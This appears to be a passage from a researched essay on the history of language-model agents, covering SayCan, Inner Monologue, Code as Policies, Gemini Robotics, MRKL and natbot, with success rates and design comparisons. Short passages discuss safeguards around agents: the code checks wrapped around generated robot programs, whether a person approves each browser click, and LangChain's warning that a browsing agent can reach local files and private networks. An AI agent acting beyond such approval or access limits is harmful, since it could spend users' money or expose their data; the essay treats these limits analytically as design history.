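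The paper's list of contributions gives a rough idea of where the effort went. Of the 45 authors, five designed or implemented SayCan itself, while 15 collected, generated or curated data. About a dozen worked on the manipulation policies, with some overlap between the groups. These numbers somewhat overstate the effort SayCan required, since a robotics group would want picking skills and demonstrations for other projects too. But without them, the robot could not have acted when SayCan chose "pick up the sponge".

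### What each side can claim

Two results support the view that strong prediction already contains most of what acting requires. Replacing FLAN with PaLM cut planning failures from 30% to 16% on the same 101 instructions, though nobody had trained PaLM to operate a robot. Ichter and Hausman called this the first time that an improvement in language models had brought a similar improvement in robotics, and suggested that robotics might keep improving as language models do. PaLM also planned nearly three-quarters of the instructions when it wrote freely, with no measurement of the kitchen.

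The opposing argument is that the language model had little to do. It ranked around fifty phrases after reading 17 examples, all written by people. The system's response to its surroundings came from the affordances, and its movements came from human demonstrations and conventional robotics. Saying that a language model can be put in a robot without training is badly misleading, because although the model needed no additional training, the robot's skills did.

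Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, used SayCan to distinguish the bare language model from the larger system that contains it. He accepted that a user might say the robot "knew" a cup was nearby if it offered to fetch one and then did so. But he thought a careful engineer might hesitate to say that it really understood the situation, especially when it had only a handful of simple actions in a controlled setting. Shanahan was writing about belief and understanding, but the distinction also applies to agency, because SayCan needed PaLM to interpret a request like the one about the spilled drink and the robot's skills to act on it.

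SayCan's evidence best supports the narrower claim that a frozen language model could take over the layer of a robot's control that turns a vague request into a sequence of known skills. That layer had been hard to build. Improving the other layers still took robot data, which later systems also used to train the language model. PaLM-E, a successor that takes in images directly, succeeded on 94.9% of a set of simulated planning tasks, compared with 36% for SayCan, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *This Language Model Speaks Robot*. PaLM-E reached 48.6% when it was trained only on data from those tasks, without its broader training mixture.

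More recent language-model agents can operate some robots directly. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post from MIT, argues that any physical robot may soon be as accessible to these agents as digital tools are now. It warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems, particularly where safety is critical, but suggests that this limitation will probably be overcome.

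## Robots that hear back and write programs, July to September 2022

SayCan gave its language model no feedback when a skill failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, July 2022) addressed this by reporting events back to the model as text. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, September 2022) replaced the list of steps with a short program that the model wrote. Both projects left the language model frozen and changed the wrapper. Wenlong Huang, the VirtualHome study's first author, worked on both.

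### Reporting back in text

The wrapper in Inner Monologue adds text to the prompt after each action, before the model chooses the next one. A success detector gives only a yes or no on whether the last action worked. A scene description gives more detail, such as a list of the objects in view, in the same format at every step. The model can also output a question, which a person or an image-reading model answers in ordinary language. People can also add text to change the task while the robot is working.

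Suppose the task is to put a Coke can in a drawer. The model chooses "pick up the coke can", but the gripper misses it. The wrapper adds the action to the prompt, followed by a line reporting that it failed. The most likely continuation is then another attempt to pick up the can, so the robot tries again. If the line had reported success, going to the drawer would have been more likely. The researchers had demonstrated this behaviour in their prompts, which included worked examples where a failed pick led to a second attempt.

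One recorded run went beyond the examples. The robot had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, but the researchers had deliberately made the purple block too heavy to lift, so the grasp failed. After a hint that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot finished the task. The hint helped a good deal, since a report of failure alone would not have explained why trying again was pointless.

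In other demonstrations, a person changed the goal partway through, then told the robot to finish the previous task, and the model switched correctly both times. It also chose "done" when someone asked the robot to stop, although no example had covered that request. Huang, Xia and colleagues present these abilities as surprising, but they show them only in individual runs, without success rates. "Monologue" is also a loose name for text that mostly comes from outside the model, as Yao and colleagues noted when comparing the method with ReAct.

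### Results with and without feedback

The researchers tested the method on a simulated tabletop, a real tabletop and the office kitchen from SayCan. On both tabletops, InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, directed a robot arm as it rearranged objects. The researchers added random errors to the arm's movements.

In the simulation, the system put blocks in bowls of the same colour 56% of the time when the model knew only which objects were present. Success reports raised this to 70%, and scene descriptions that tracked the completed sub-tasks raised it to 82%. Stacking all the blocks was much harder, with equivalent rates of 4%, 10% and 26%. Feedback made no real difference when the task was to move every block to one side or corner. In the scene-description version, the model also wrote out what remained after each step, so some of the advantage may have come from that writing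 rather than the extra information.

On the real table, the tasks were to finish a stack of blocks and to sort fruit from bottles. The system succeeded 20% of the time without feedback during the task, 45% with updated lists of visible and hidden objects, 40% with reports on whether each move had succeeded, and 90% with both. The combination helps because the success reports show when a move has failed, and the object lists help the model work out which objects on the table still need moving.

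The kitchen experiment reused SayCan's skills and value functions and added reports on whether each action had succeeded. In half the conditions, a person deliberately made the robot's actions fail.

| Kitchen tasks | SayCan, undisturbed | With feedback, undisturbed | SayCan, disturbed | With feedback, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 50.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Manipulation and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
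| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 44.4% |

Without disturbances, feedback helped in only one of the three groups. With disturbances, SayCan almost never finished, and feedback allowed between an eighth and nearly half of the attempts to succeed, depending on the group. Most disturbed attempts still failed. These results are consistent with feedback mattering mainly when something goes wrong, but the figures are rough because the groups were small (44.4% probably means four runs out of nine).

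A frozen model could therefore adjust to events it could not sense if something else, often a person, put them into words. In parts of the work, human observers or scripts supplied the scene descriptions, which avoided the hard problem of getting a vision system to write them. If the success detector missed a success, the robot repeated a step it had already completed, and if it missed a failure, the model continued as though the step had succeeded, as SayCan did. Sometimes the model ignored correct feedback and proposed actions with objects that were not there.

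### Programs instead of steps

Inner Monologue still depended on a library of skills. If someone asks a robot to move a Coke can a bit to the right, a model that plans in sentences can write "move a bit right", but the robot needs a skill that does this. Each new skill may require more data and training. Liang and colleagues avoided this by having Codex write a Python program. In this example, the program makes the robot pick up the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and moves the gripper there.

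The prompt starts with hints, mostly `import` lines that name the functions available for seeing and moving. Worked examples follow, each with an instruction written as a code comment and the program that carries it out. A new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues the prompt with code.

Writing code lets the model choose numbers as well as actions. In one example, a program moves the robot right at a speed of 0.1 until the camera detects an apple. The next instruction is to do it again, but faster, to the left and with a banana. The model's new program moves the robot left at 0.2, a speed nobody had specified, until the camera detects a banana.

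Before running a program, the wrapper rejects any code that imports other software, uses Python's special double-underscore names or calls functions that execute arbitrary text as code. These checks protect the computer but do not cover where the arm will move.

### Filling in missing functions

The model may also call functions that do not exist yet, in which case the wrapper asks it to write them. This simplified example follows one in the paper. The instruction is to put the largest block in the blue bowl, and the model writes:

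```
block = largest(find_objects("block"))
pick_and_place(block, get_position("blue bowl"))
```

People have supplied `find_objects`, `get_position` and `pick_and_place`, but nobody has defined `largest`. The wrapper finds the gap by parsing the program and checking each function name against those it knows. It then sends the missing name to a second prompt, whose examples are all about writing functions, and gets back:

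```
def largest(names):
    return max(names, key=area)
```

This definition relies on `area`, which is missing too, so the wrapper repeats the procedure:

```
def area(name):
    x1, y1, x2, y2 = get_box_xyxy(name)
    return (x2 - x1) * (y2 - y1)
```

The function `get_box_xyxy` already exists, so there is nothing left to generate and the program can run. It takes an object's name and returns the corners of the rectangle around that object in the camera image. In the original example, the prompt did not explain what the equivalent function returned, and the model inferred it from the name. Liang and colleagues call this process of filling in undefined functions hierarchical code generation. Later instructions can reuse the new functions, an idea that Voyager, a Minecraft agent, took much further in 2023.

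Hierarchical generation helped strong models most. Liang and colleagues wrote 37 robotics programming problems, such as finding the closest of several points or checking whether one box lies inside another. With the technique, the larger Codex model solved 95% of them, up from 81%, or about five more problems, and a large instruction-tuned GPT-3 went from 68% to 84%. The smaller Codex model gained only three points and the smallest GPT-3 two. On HumanEval, a standard set of general programming problems, the larger Codex model solved 39.8% with a single sampled answer, up from 34.9%.

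### Programs against a trained policy

Liang and colleagues tested Code as Policies on complete tasks using a simulated arm with ten coloured blocks and ten bowls. They took eight multi-step tasks from earlier work, including Inner Monologue, and added six that required more exact spatial reasoning, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. The baselines were CLIPort, a policy trained by imitation on 30,000 demonstrations, and a language model that planned in sentences. Code as Policies received one example of each task that counted as familiar.

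| Test condition | Task type | CLIPort | Planner writing sentences | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions and details | Multi-step | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Familiar instructions and details | Spatial | 97.3% | – | 89.3% |
| Familiar instructions, new details | Multi-step | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Familiar instructions, new details | Spatial | 0.0% | – | 73.3% |
| New instructions and details | Multi-step | 0.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
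| New instructions and details | Spatial | 0.01% | – | 62.0% |

"Details" are specifics such as which block to move or which corner to use. CLIPort, the trained policy, did best on familiar spatial tasks but failed almost completely when the instructions were new. Both language-model systems handled new instructions much better, although the planner without code could not attempt the spatial tasks. But CLIPort had to learn how to turn images into movements, while the programs could call functions that people had already written for seeing and moving. The results favour combining a language model with those functions, but they do not show that a language model has learned more about manipulation than CLIPort has.

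The method also ran on real robots, which drew shapes, arranged toys on a table and moved around a kitchen. The researchers reported no success rates for these tasks, so the evidence that the method works outside a simulator is weaker than the evidence for SayCan, which raters judged on 101 instructions.

The method had other limits. A program could respond only to what its perception functions could describe, and no vision model of the time could tell whether a path was "bumpy". The system usually failed on instructions far more complex than its examples. Liang and colleagues doubted that it could build a house out of blocks, since no example involved a complex three-dimensional structure. The method also assumed that every instruction was possible, whereas SayCan's affordances gave a low score to actions likely to fail.

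*Robots That Write Their Own Code*, a blog post published that November (Liang and Zeng, 2022), presented the work as a way to save experts from reprogramming a robot for each new task. That description is fair, although somebody still had to connect the cameras and motors to usable functions. After that, a sentence could replace a good deal of programming.

### What each interface left to the model

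| System | What the model could decide | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Which skill to run next, and when to stop | The skills, their labels, the affordances and the worked examples |
| Inner Monologue | The same, plus how to respond to a failure or a new request | The skills, which events to report and how to word them |
| Code as Policies | The order of actions, distances, speeds, conditions, loops and new functions | The basic functions for seeing and moving, the checks on the code and the worked examples |

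The interfaces differ most clearly after a failed grasp. SayCan carries on regardless. Inner Monologue calls the model again, which can repeat the action or propose something else. In Code as Policies, the program can contain a loop that repeats until the gripper holds the object, so the robot can correct itself many times a second without another call to the model. But the model has to account for the problem when it writes the loop. If the block is too heavy, a loop with no limit will run forever, and the model will not be called again to suggest a lighter one.

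Under the working definition, an agent adjusts its actions to what happens. In Inner Monologue, the model makes these adjustments during the task, while in Code as Policies it writes the rules for them beforehand and plays no part while the program runs. Code as Policies gives the model more control over how the robot moves but less opportunity to revise its decisions. A wrapper can combine the two approaches, and later systems did, according to the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which credits Code as Policies with establishing programs as robot policies and lists successors that monitor execution and repeatedly return to the model.

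### The division of labour in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's recent robots still separate planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes an orchestrator that breaks a task into steps, checks whether each step has succeeded and decides when to move on. The orchestrator is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. It calls a second model, the action model, as a tool to turn instructions and camera images into movements. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator can look up the weather and then tell the action model to pack a rain jacket.

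This closely resembles SayCan with Inner Monologue's feedback, and the report cites both as earlier work on long tasks. But the action model accepts instructions in ordinary language, so the orchestrator no longer chooses from a fixed list. The orchestrator can also judge success from camera images, without a separate detector to describe the result in words.

The action model now also does some of the reasoning. It learned from demonstrations on three kinds of robot and from text, images and video from the internet. It can write short notes about its next movement before making it. In one run, a water bottle slipped out of a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the model's next note was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. In 2022, a recovery like that required the wrapper to report the failure to a separate planner.

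Separating the two models still helped on long tasks. The Gemini Robotics Team tested eight such tasks, including sorting rubbish by local rules and returning objects to their original positions. They used a progress score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. The action model alone scored at most 44%, but with the specialised orchestrator, scores were often near 80%. The action model was smaller and built mainly for movement, so the comparison does not rule out a single larger model doing both jobs.

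They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator. This is the closest modern equivalent to the 2022 method of using an off-the-shelf language model.

| Cause of failure | General-purpose orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failing to complete a step | 13% | 9% |
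| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

DeepMind had trained the specialised orchestrator further on reasoning about physical space, planning and progress, and most of the improvement came from fewer planning errors. Even a general model far more capable than PaLM planned noticeably worse than this orchestrator. So DeepMind still separates the planner from the controller, but it no longer relies on a planner that has had no training for robots.

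The 2026 models keep this arrangement. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that DeepMind released in July, takes in text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Engineers register an action model or a navigation program as a tool for the planner to call, according to Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2, son IA qui fait collaborer plusieurs robots*, and the robot can keep moving while the planner works out the next step. Planner and controller are less distinct than they were in SayCan, though, because the action models are now built from language models too. DeepMind used its small Gemma models to build the version that runs on the robot itself, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026).

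Movement remains unreliable on some tasks. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives DeepMind's own results for the July action model on a humanoid robot, which picked objects off a shelf 76.3% of the time but off the floor only 45.7%. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. DeepMind announced a newer action model in November, in Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* relays Google's report that robots using the newer model succeeded 96% of the time at sorting car parts into trays in a Mercedes-Benz pilot. That job is repetitive and uses a known set of objects, so the result is little evidence of how well the robots would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

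Language models also still control robots by writing programs. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes Gemini 2.0 operating robots through generated code without fine-tuning on robot actions, much as Codex did in 2022. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies the connection to the physical world as the main bottleneck for this approach. Code works in discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on calibration, contact and the shape of its body. In 2022, people handled most of these physical details when they wrote the functions that the generated code called, and a stronger code model does not improve how well an existing grasping function works.

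## MRKL routes questions to calculators and databases, May 2022

Between SayCan in April and Inner Monologue in July, the Israeli company AI21 Labs published a system that answered typed questions and involved no robot. Karpas and colleagues called the design MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language), pronounced "miracle". Like SayCan, it used a language model to interpret a request and left the rest to other components, in this case mostly calculators, databases and websites. The researchers tried prompting a language model with a few worked examples to do the interpreting. That worked for the simplest questions but was too unreliable for the rest, so they trained that part of the system.

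### Experts and a router

A MRKL system has a set of modules, called experts, and a router that decides which module handles an input and with what arguments. Some experts are neural, such as a general-purpose language model or a smaller model specialised for one task. Others are symbolic, meaning ordinary programs that follow explicit rules, such as a calculator or a database query. AI21 built a version called Jurassic-X around its large language model Jurassic-1. It supported 55 specialised modules, according to Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 and co-author of the MRKL paper (Kahn and Vanian, 2022, *What an A.I. ‘Miracle’ says about the future of business technology*).

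Suppose someone types, "I had twelve balls and lost one. How many are left?"

1. The router picks the calculator.
2. It extracts the arguments, which are the numbers 12 and 1 and the operation of subtraction.
3. It sends the calculator an expression such as `12 - 1`.
4. The calculator returns 11, and the system gives that as its answer. Jurassic-1 may write a sentence around the number.

The second step is the hard one. The user could have written "12" or "a dozen", or said that somebody took a ball. None of these wordings mentions subtraction, so the router has to infer from the story that one ball fewer remains. If it extracted addition by mistake, the calculator would add the numbers correctly and return the wrong answer, 13.

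If no expert fits, such as when the user wants a poem about the lost ball, the router passes the request to the general language model. Karpas and colleagues call this a safe fallback. Adding experts should therefore leave the system no worse than the language model alone, provided the router recognises when no expert applies.

### Why AI21 did not rely on one model

Two of the motives concern information that a language model does not have. Its knowledge stops when its training data ends, so it cannot give today's exchange rate. The Jerusalem Post, covering the launch, quoted Shoham's example that a model trained before November 2020 would still name Donald Trump as the US president. A language model also lacks a company's private records, such as its client list. A module that queries the right source can provide both kinds of information, which better text prediction would not.

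Arithmetic was another motive. Shoham had pointed out in *Language models that reason* that GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 could add one- and two-digit numbers but produced nonsense for 1,123 plus 5,813. GPT-3's published accuracy on addition fell from 100% with two digits to 80.4% with three, 25.5% with four and 9.3% with five. Karpas and colleagues wrote that certain kinds of reasoning are beyond the reach of neural networks, which now looks too strong as a claim about arithmetic. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes later research in which a model trained by a different method developed an efficient internal procedure for multiplication that the standard model never developed. But a calculator was already reliable and cost almost nothing to run.

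The last motive was the cost of fine-tuning. A company could fine-tune a separate copy of a large model for each task, but it would then have to store and run all the copies. It could instead fine-tune one model on many tasks together. Adding a task later would then mean retraining on all of them, because training on the new task alone tends to damage performance on the old ones (catastrophic forgetting). Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022) noted in AI21's companion paper, *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*, that training such models could cost millions of dollars.

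Levine and colleagues proposed freezing the large model and training small components around it. In one test, a small trained network supplied part of the input to a frozen model with 7 billion parameters. This combination averaged 61.9 on a broad collection of language tasks, compared with 61.6 for an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same collection.

### Ten trained vectors

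Karpas and colleagues took the same approach to the router. They adapted J1-Large, the 7-billion-parameter version of Jurassic-1, by prompt tuning, a method from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021).

A language model begins by turning each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A written prompt can only supply vectors that belong to real tokens. Prompt tuning places a few extra vectors in front of the input and lets training set their values. If $X$ is an input and $Y$ the correct output, training tries to raise

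$$\Pr_{\theta;\,\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where $P$ is the sequence of extra vectors, $\theta_P$ stands for the numbers in them, and $\theta$ for the model's own weights. In the router's case, $X$ might be "How much is 5 plus 3?" and $Y$ the expression `5 + 3`. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm works out how to change the numbers in $P$ to make the correct expressions more likely. It adjusts those numbers and leaves $\theta$ alone.

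The router used ten extra vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so training adjusted 40,960 numbers, or about six for every million weights in J1-Large. These vectors work like a prompt, though Lester and colleagues found that learned vectors mostly had no clear interpretation in words. J1-Large stayed frozen, but the router still needed supervised training on questions paired with correct outputs.

### What the router learned from templates

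A program generated the training questions by filling templates such as "How much is {x} plus {y}?" with numbers, so nobody had to spend months collecting demonstrations, as SayCan's operators did. Because the calculator did the arithmetic, every wrong answer in these experiments came from the router passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

In the first experiment, Karpas and colleagues trained the router on 40 one-digit sums and tested it on numbers with up to nine digits. It got every addition question right. A second router, trained on one-digit multiplication, scored 98% on six-digit numbers and 100% on every other length. The paper compares these results with GPT-3's 9.3% on five-digit addition, but GPT-3 had to work out the answer, whereas the router only had to copy the digits into an expression. The comparison is a good argument for using a calculator but provides little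 evidence that training the router helped, because J1-Large also scored 100% at every length with ten examples in an ordinary prompt.

A router trained on numbers written as digits scored only 15.6% when the test questions spelled them out, while one trained on number words scored 98.7% on questions with digits. A router trained on addition scored 97% on multiplication but only 48% on division.

Questions with two operations produced the most uneven results. After training on single operations only, the router was always right when adding three numbers, but it scored 1% on questions such as "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" In a separate experiment, the training set included about half of the 29 possible two-operation formulas, and the test used the others. Accuracy averaged above 90% for 22 of the formulas but only 41% for the formula in that question.

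The router was therefore reliable on the kinds of questions that someone had anticipated and covered with templates. Karpas and colleagues motivated the router with a story about losing a ball, but none of the templates contained such a story, so the experiments don't show how well it would handle that sort of question. The experiments also tested only how well the router extracted arguments. Karpas and colleagues left its other task, choosing between modules, for a separate discussion.

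### A written prompt against a trained one

An appendix to the paper compares prompt tuning with few-shot prompting, the method most of the other 2022 systems used. The few-shot prompt contained ten examples drawn from the training set, and both methods faced the same test questions. These are the results for addition with the numbers written as words:

| Digits in each number | Few-shot prompt | Prompt tuning |
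|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 100% |
| 4 | 62% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% |
| 6 | 38% | 100% |
| 7 | 17% | 98% |
| 8 | 3% | 99% |
| 9 | 0% | 98% |

The few-shot prompt probably did so well with digits and so badly with numbers written as words because the model can copy digits piece by piece. To turn "four hundred and eighty-two million, nine hundred and seven thousand, three hundred and fifteen" into "482,907,315", it has to put every digit in the right place.

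The researchers also varied the phrasing. Both methods saw only the first format below in their examples.

| Question format | Few-shot prompt | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| How much is {x} plus {y}? | 100% | 100% |
| What is {x} plus {y}? | 100% | 100% |
| What is the result of {x} plus {y}? | 98% | 100% |
| What is the sum of {x} and {y}? | 78% | 100% |
| The sum of {x} and {y} is | 22% | 99.3% |

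The last format is the only one that isn't a question. Prompt tuning also had trouble with it on division, averaging 73% with very large differences between training runs.

These results suggest that a wrapper may have to do more than draw out abilities a language model already has. J1-Large could extract simple sums from a prompt, but it failed after small changes in wording that would not confuse a person. Karpas and colleagues concluded that "there is no free lunch, but that lunch is in many cases affordable". The router needed separate training for each module to extract arguments reliably. For the calculator, that meant writing some templates and running a few thousand training steps.

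The comparison put prompting at a disadvantage, though. The few-shot prompt held ten examples, while the training set for the question-format test held 400, so some of the gap may come from the number of examples. J1-Large was also small, with a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. In VirtualHome, only the larger models had produced plausible plans from a prompt, so a larger model might have done better with prompting alone here too.

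Karpas and colleagues at AI21 also had a stricter standard than the robotics groups. They wanted the reliability of a commercial product, which a prompt good enough for a demonstration did not provide. SayCan's 74% success rate in the mock kitchen was impressive for a robot, but it would be too low for a calculator.

Later systems mostly dropped the specially trained router. LangChain's version of MRKL used a written prompt to have the model choose a tool, and several other 2022 systems used instruction-tuned models. AI21's own later models can do the router's job themselves. In *Tool calling*, a lesson from DeepLearning.AI, a developer describes an addition function and a multiplication function to AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large. The model names the multiplication function and fills in the arguments when asked to multiply two numbers, but calls neither function when asked for the capital of France.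 The developer doesn't have to train anything, though a model's makers can do that work beforehand by training it to use tools in general.

### Whether routing is agency

The MRKL router chooses where to send a question based on what the user wants, which satisfies the first half of the working definition of agency. The lost-ball example lacks the second half, adjusting to what happens. The system finishes once the calculator returns 11, so the router makes no further decision that could use the result.

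Designers also fixed MRKL's modules in advance, but that matters less for agency than whether a system chooses again after every action. SayCan does, so it has a better claim to be an agent, even though people wrote its list of skills too.

MRKL could in principle take several steps by passing one module's output to another. A question about Apple's share price in Moroccan dirhams could go first to a stock-price service and then to a currency converter. According to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs claims it’s building the next phase of natural language processing*, Shoham said that Jurassic-X could break a complex question into simpler ones and combine the answers. Karpas and colleagues list this ability among the benefits of the design but report no tests of it. How much agency it would add depends on when the router chooses the second step. If it chooses after it gets the share price, and tries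 another source when the price is missing, it is responding to the result of the first step. If it chooses both steps at the start, it is closer to the VirtualHome planner.

More recent definitions disagree about where such a system belongs. Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* places agency on a continuous scale. A model that only selects a branch of a program is a router, near the bottom. A tool caller, one level higher, selects a function and its arguments, and a multi-step agent also controls whether the program continues. MRKL's router extracts arguments as well as picking a module, so it would count as a tool caller despite its name. Anthropic instead separates workflows, in which code written in advance directs models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. When MRKL answers a single question, it is a workflow by this definition, because its designers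 fixed the sequence of routing, extracting, calling and answering.

Shoham himself later complained about "agentwashing", his word for calling almost any tool that strings commands together an agent. In *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*, he wanted to separate simple scripts from agents with real autonomy. A router that makes one choice from a fixed list is closer to a script, even though a language model makes the choice.

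MRKL's published examples also count as tool AI in Karnofsky's sense, but only because the designers connected modules that return information. A call to an outside service can place an order as well as look up a price, and the router would select and fill in either call in the same way. Connecting a module that places orders would make the router's errors more serious without giving it any new ability to detect or correct them.

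## natbot drives a web browser with GPT-3, September 2022

On 29 September 2022, nearly five months after the MRKL paper, Nat Friedman (2022), a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, posted a video of GPT-3 operating Chrome. Through the browser, GPT-3 could in principle place real orders. Friedman had been playing with the idea for a couple of days, and he called the demo "quite flakey" and "just a toy". Four minutes later, he created a repository for the code, named natbot, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

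The script is a few hundred lines of Python and uses GPT-3 without training it to browse. Friedman reported no success rates, so natbot is good evidence that such a loop could run, but not of how often it finished a task. The code is more informative than the video, and the details below follow an adapted copy later included in the software library LangChain.

### Turning a page into text

GPT-3 could read only text, and a web page contains far more text than it could read at once. A browser stores each page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM), which includes every menu, image, script and invisible container. Friedman wrote that the hardest part was getting the DOM out of Chrome and turning it into something GPT-3 could read in a single prompt. A freelancer he found on Upwork helped him with this. He had hardly worked on the wording of the prompt.

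The script converts the page in five steps:

1. Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from a program, opens a window and loads the page.
2. Chrome's debugging protocol supplies a snapshot of the DOM, including each element's position and whether it responds to clicks.
3. The script discards styling, program code and everything outside the visible part of the page.
4. It attaches the text inside a link or button to that link or button, and keeps a few descriptive labels, such as the hint inside an empty search box.
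5. It classifies what remains as links, buttons, inputs, images or plain text, and numbers the elements from zero. It also records the coordinates of each element's centre in a table that GPT-3 never receives.

A link to a shop's home page might appear as `<link id=0>Home</link>`. LangChain's version passes at most 4,500 characters of this list to GPT-3, so on a crowded page the model may not receive everything on the screen. Scrolling may not help, because the scroll command moves the page by a full window height and can push the missing elements off the top before they reach a prompt.

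GPT-3 also couldn't tell how far down the page it was, because the code fills a line about the scrollbar with placeholder numbers and never sends it. A programmer who had built something similar replied to Friedman that simplifying the page discards other useful clues, such as the class names developers give to elements. The programmer suggested using machine vision to find the text and buttons instead.

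### Five commands and three examples

The prompt tells GPT-3 that it is controlling a browser and lists five commands. The model can scroll up, scroll down, click on a numbered element, type text into an element, or type text and press Enter.

In the prompt, Friedman also advised GPT-3 to start on Google, search for the best page for its goal and then work on that page. He added that its next command after submitting a search should probably be a click. He had therefore planned the first steps of almost any task, and GPT-3 had to work out the details.

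Three worked examples follow. In the first, the goal is to find a two-bedroom house in Anchorage for under $750,000, and the correct command is to search Google for "anchorage redfin". The goal does not mention Redfin, a property website, so the example shows GPT-3 that it should use its own knowledge to choose a site. The other two involve a restaurant booking, first on Google and then on the booking site OpenTable. All three demonstrate the same command, typing text and pressing Enter, so GPT-3 had to rely on the written instructions for clicking and scrolling.

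Suppose the goal is to order a blue umbrella, and the browser has reached this page of an invented shop:

```
<link id=0>Home</link>
<input id=1 alt="Search the shop"></input>
<link id=2>Black umbrella, £12</link>
<link id=3>Blue umbrella, £14</link>
<link id=4>Returns policy</link>
```

The script puts this list into the prompt after the examples, together with the goal, the page's address and the previous command. The prompt ends where the next command should go, and the model is likely to continue with `CLICK 3`. The script looks up the centre of element 3 in its table, say 640 pixels across and 410 down, and clicks there. The umbrella's page loads, the script converts it into a new list, and the next turn begins.

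GPT-3 does not always produce the most likely command, because sampling involves chance. LangChain's original settings reduced this problem by having GPT-3 write ten short replies and return the three with the highest probability. Unlike WebGPT, which chose between answers with a separately trained model, natbot ranked replies only by the probability GPT-3 assigned to them.

### A memory of one command

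natbot keeps only the last command, while the general wrapper loop keeps a growing history. Even a single command can be hard to interpret, because the element numbering restarts on every page. After the blue umbrella's page loads, the prompt still contains `CLICK 3` as the previous command, but element 3 might now be the "Add to basket" button, and nothing in the prompt connects the command to the umbrella. A typed search is a more useful record because the command includes the search words.

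This limits how well natbot can adjust to what happens. If GPT-3 adds the umbrella to the basket and the shop updates a counter at the top of the page, the next prompt will probably include the new number. If the shop doesn't visibly change the page, the prompt will be almost the same as before, and GPT-3 may add a second umbrella. Unlike Inner Monologue, natbot has no success detector to prevent this.

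Some errors never reach GPT-3. If GPT-3 outputs an element number that is not in the table, LangChain's version prints "Could not find element" for the person running the program but does not add the message to the prompt. The table also keeps old entries after a click leads to a new page. If the old page had 50 elements and the new one has 20, a command to click on element 40 clicks where that element was on the old page.

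GPT-3 also has no command for stopping. SayCan could choose "done", but all five of natbot's commands act on the page, so a person or another program has to notice that the umbrella has been ordered.

Even so, natbot meets both parts of the working definition of agency. GPT-3 chooses each command to pursue a goal, and the page that results from one command affects the next. Natbot has less memory than a good agent needs, but it can respond to unexpected pages.

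It also needed no library of robot skills and no trained affordances. People had already designed websites around clicking and typing, with clearly labeled buttons. Friedman could reuse that work, which is probably the main reason such a small script could handle so many tasks. He spent most of his own effort on converting the page into text that GPT-3 could use.

### Who approves the click

The five commands do not distinguish looking from buying. The model uses the same command, with a different number, to click on a returns policy or on a button that confirms a payment. So it matters a good deal whether a person checks each command before the browser carries it out.

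In a blog post the following day, *nat/natbot*, Willison (2022) called the script an "extremely devious hack" that offered a chat-style way to drive the browser. This suggests that the user stayed involved while the script ran, though they may not have had to approve every command.

In LangChain's version of natbot, one component sends the prompt to the language model and returns a command as text, and a separate component can click, type and scroll. A programmer can connect the two directly or have a person confirm each command first. This is almost exactly the choice between a tool and an agent that Karnofsky described.

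LangChain also warns that the browser can open files on the user's computer and pages on a private network, which checking payments alone would not prevent. It advises developers to restrict who can use the browser and what it can reach.

### Shameem's attempt to buy AirPods

Friedman credited an earlier demo as his inspiration. In June 2021, the programmer Sharif Shameem (2021) gave GPT-3 access to Chrome and asked it to buy him AirPods. The model reached the product page on Walmart's website but then got sidetracked by the privacy policy.

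Shameem handled long pages differently, splitting the simplified DOM into pieces and giving each piece to GPT-3 in a separate prompt, along with the goal and the possible actions. Each prompt produced a proposed action, and further prompts chose between the proposals in tournament-like rounds.

Suppose a page must be split into 16 pieces and each selection prompt can compare four proposals. The first round produces 16 proposals, the second reduces them to four, and the third chooses one, for a total of 21 calls to GPT-3. A page four times as long takes 85 calls but only four rounds. If all the calls in a round run at the same time, the waiting time grows with the logarithm of the page's length, as Shameem claimed, although total computation still grows roughly in proportion to the length.

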